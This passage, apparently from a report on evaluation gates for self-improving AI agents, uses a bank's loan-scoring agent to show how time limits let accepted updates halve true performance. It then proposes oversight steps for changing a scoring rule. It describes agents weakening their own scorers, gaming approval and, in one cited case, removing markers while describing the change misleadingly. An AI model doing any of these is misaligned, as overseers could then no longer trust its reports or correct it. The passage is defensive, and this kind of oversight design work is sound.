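Most real evaluations already have limits of this kind, so the theorem is not a reason to abandon automatic gates. It doesn't rule out self-improvement, or a gate that is nearly always right about the changes it will receive. A gate can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, but a more useful one accepts only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must still miss infinitely many real improvements.

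### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

Even a gate that judges the measured score perfectly can accept changes that make an agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct a general example, shown here with ten tasks. Suppose the gate allows one minute per task. The first agent solves all ten but takes two minutes on each, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. Each update lets the agent finish one slow task within the minute but makes it fail another.

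| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time and the gate can't distinguish a slow success from a failure. This happens even if the agent doesn't cheat and knows nothing about the gate.

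Whether this is a real loss depends on the reason for the time limit. If the bank needs each loan decision within 50 milliseconds, it can't use a slower one, and the last agent is the best. If the limit only makes testing cheaper, the bank has lost half of what the agent could do.

A test with a three-minute limit would reveal the loss after the first update. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally running a longer evaluation. Nobody knows how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these evaluations. It also seems wise to compare each new agent with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that a person approved. A drop from 10 to 9 between successive versions could be mistaken for noise, but several such drops could add up to a drop from 10 to 5, which is much harder to dismiss.

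### A procedure for changing the rule

Suppose the bank's agent proposes a new version of evaluate.py that also measures errors for applicants under 25. The agent can draft it from the specification, without access to the existing scorer. The bank could then follow the steps in this table. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What the bank does | Evidence |
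|---|---|---|
| Keep proposals apart from approval | The agent puts its draft in a folder that the scorer never uses, and the old rule stays in force | Partly tested: agents in the Red Queen system proposed reviewers, and fixed software chose between them |
| Use an untouched reference test | The bank tries the new rule on old classifiers whose quality it already knows | Tested in the Red Queen system, with human decisions as the reference |
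| Run the old and new rules side by side | It scores the same recent work with both and examines the disagreements | Partly tested: Iacob and colleagues made this comparison after the search, not as a condition for approval |
| Evaluate periodically with a larger budget | It sometimes uses more applications and longer time limits | Inference from the drift example |
| Leave the decision to a person outside the loop | An employee approves or rejects the new rule | Inference: the gate theorem doesn't cover human decisions, but that is no evidence that they are good |
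| Replace the old scores | After a change, it scores rival classifiers again before comparing them | Tested in the Red Queen system |

The first step is necessary because an agent that will be scored by the new rule can gain from making that rule easier to satisfy. In theory, current-RF optimization would remove some of this incentive, but developers don't usually train language models that way. The bank should also avoid rewarding the agent for each accepted proposal, since the agent could then game the approval process.

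The reference test evaluates scoring rules, not agents. It could include classifiers that did well or badly on real loans, submissions with known exploits, and a submission that does nothing. A good rule should rank the classifiers by how well they did and give the exploits no credit. The agent shouldn't see these cases or get detailed feedback about them, as with any held-out test.

The mix of reference cases can determine which rule looks better. If 50 of 100 patches are bad, the rates in the earlier table imply about 48 mistakes for the earlier DeepSWE reviewers and 36 for the last one. But only about 25% of the patches that the last reviewer judged during the search were bad. With that mix, the earlier reviewers would make 29 mistakes per 100 patches, accepting 21 bad ones and rejecting 8 good ones. The last reviewer would make 45, accepting 5 bad ones and rejecting 40 good ones. It would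 be the better choice only if accepting a bad patch did at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one.

The reference test can't show how much each kind of mistake matters, so the person who approves the rule has to decide. That person should see the exact changes to the code and the cases where the two rules disagree, as well as the agent's explanation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, someone who read only the comment about a "structured format" could easily have missed that the agent had removed the markers.

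In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving agents could change much faster than people can audit them. The bank could let an automatic gate handle ordinary changes to the agent and require human approval only for changes to the scorer and anything that supplies its input. These approvals need not take much time. The long DeepSWE search replaced its code reviewer only 11 times, so a person could have examined every replacement.
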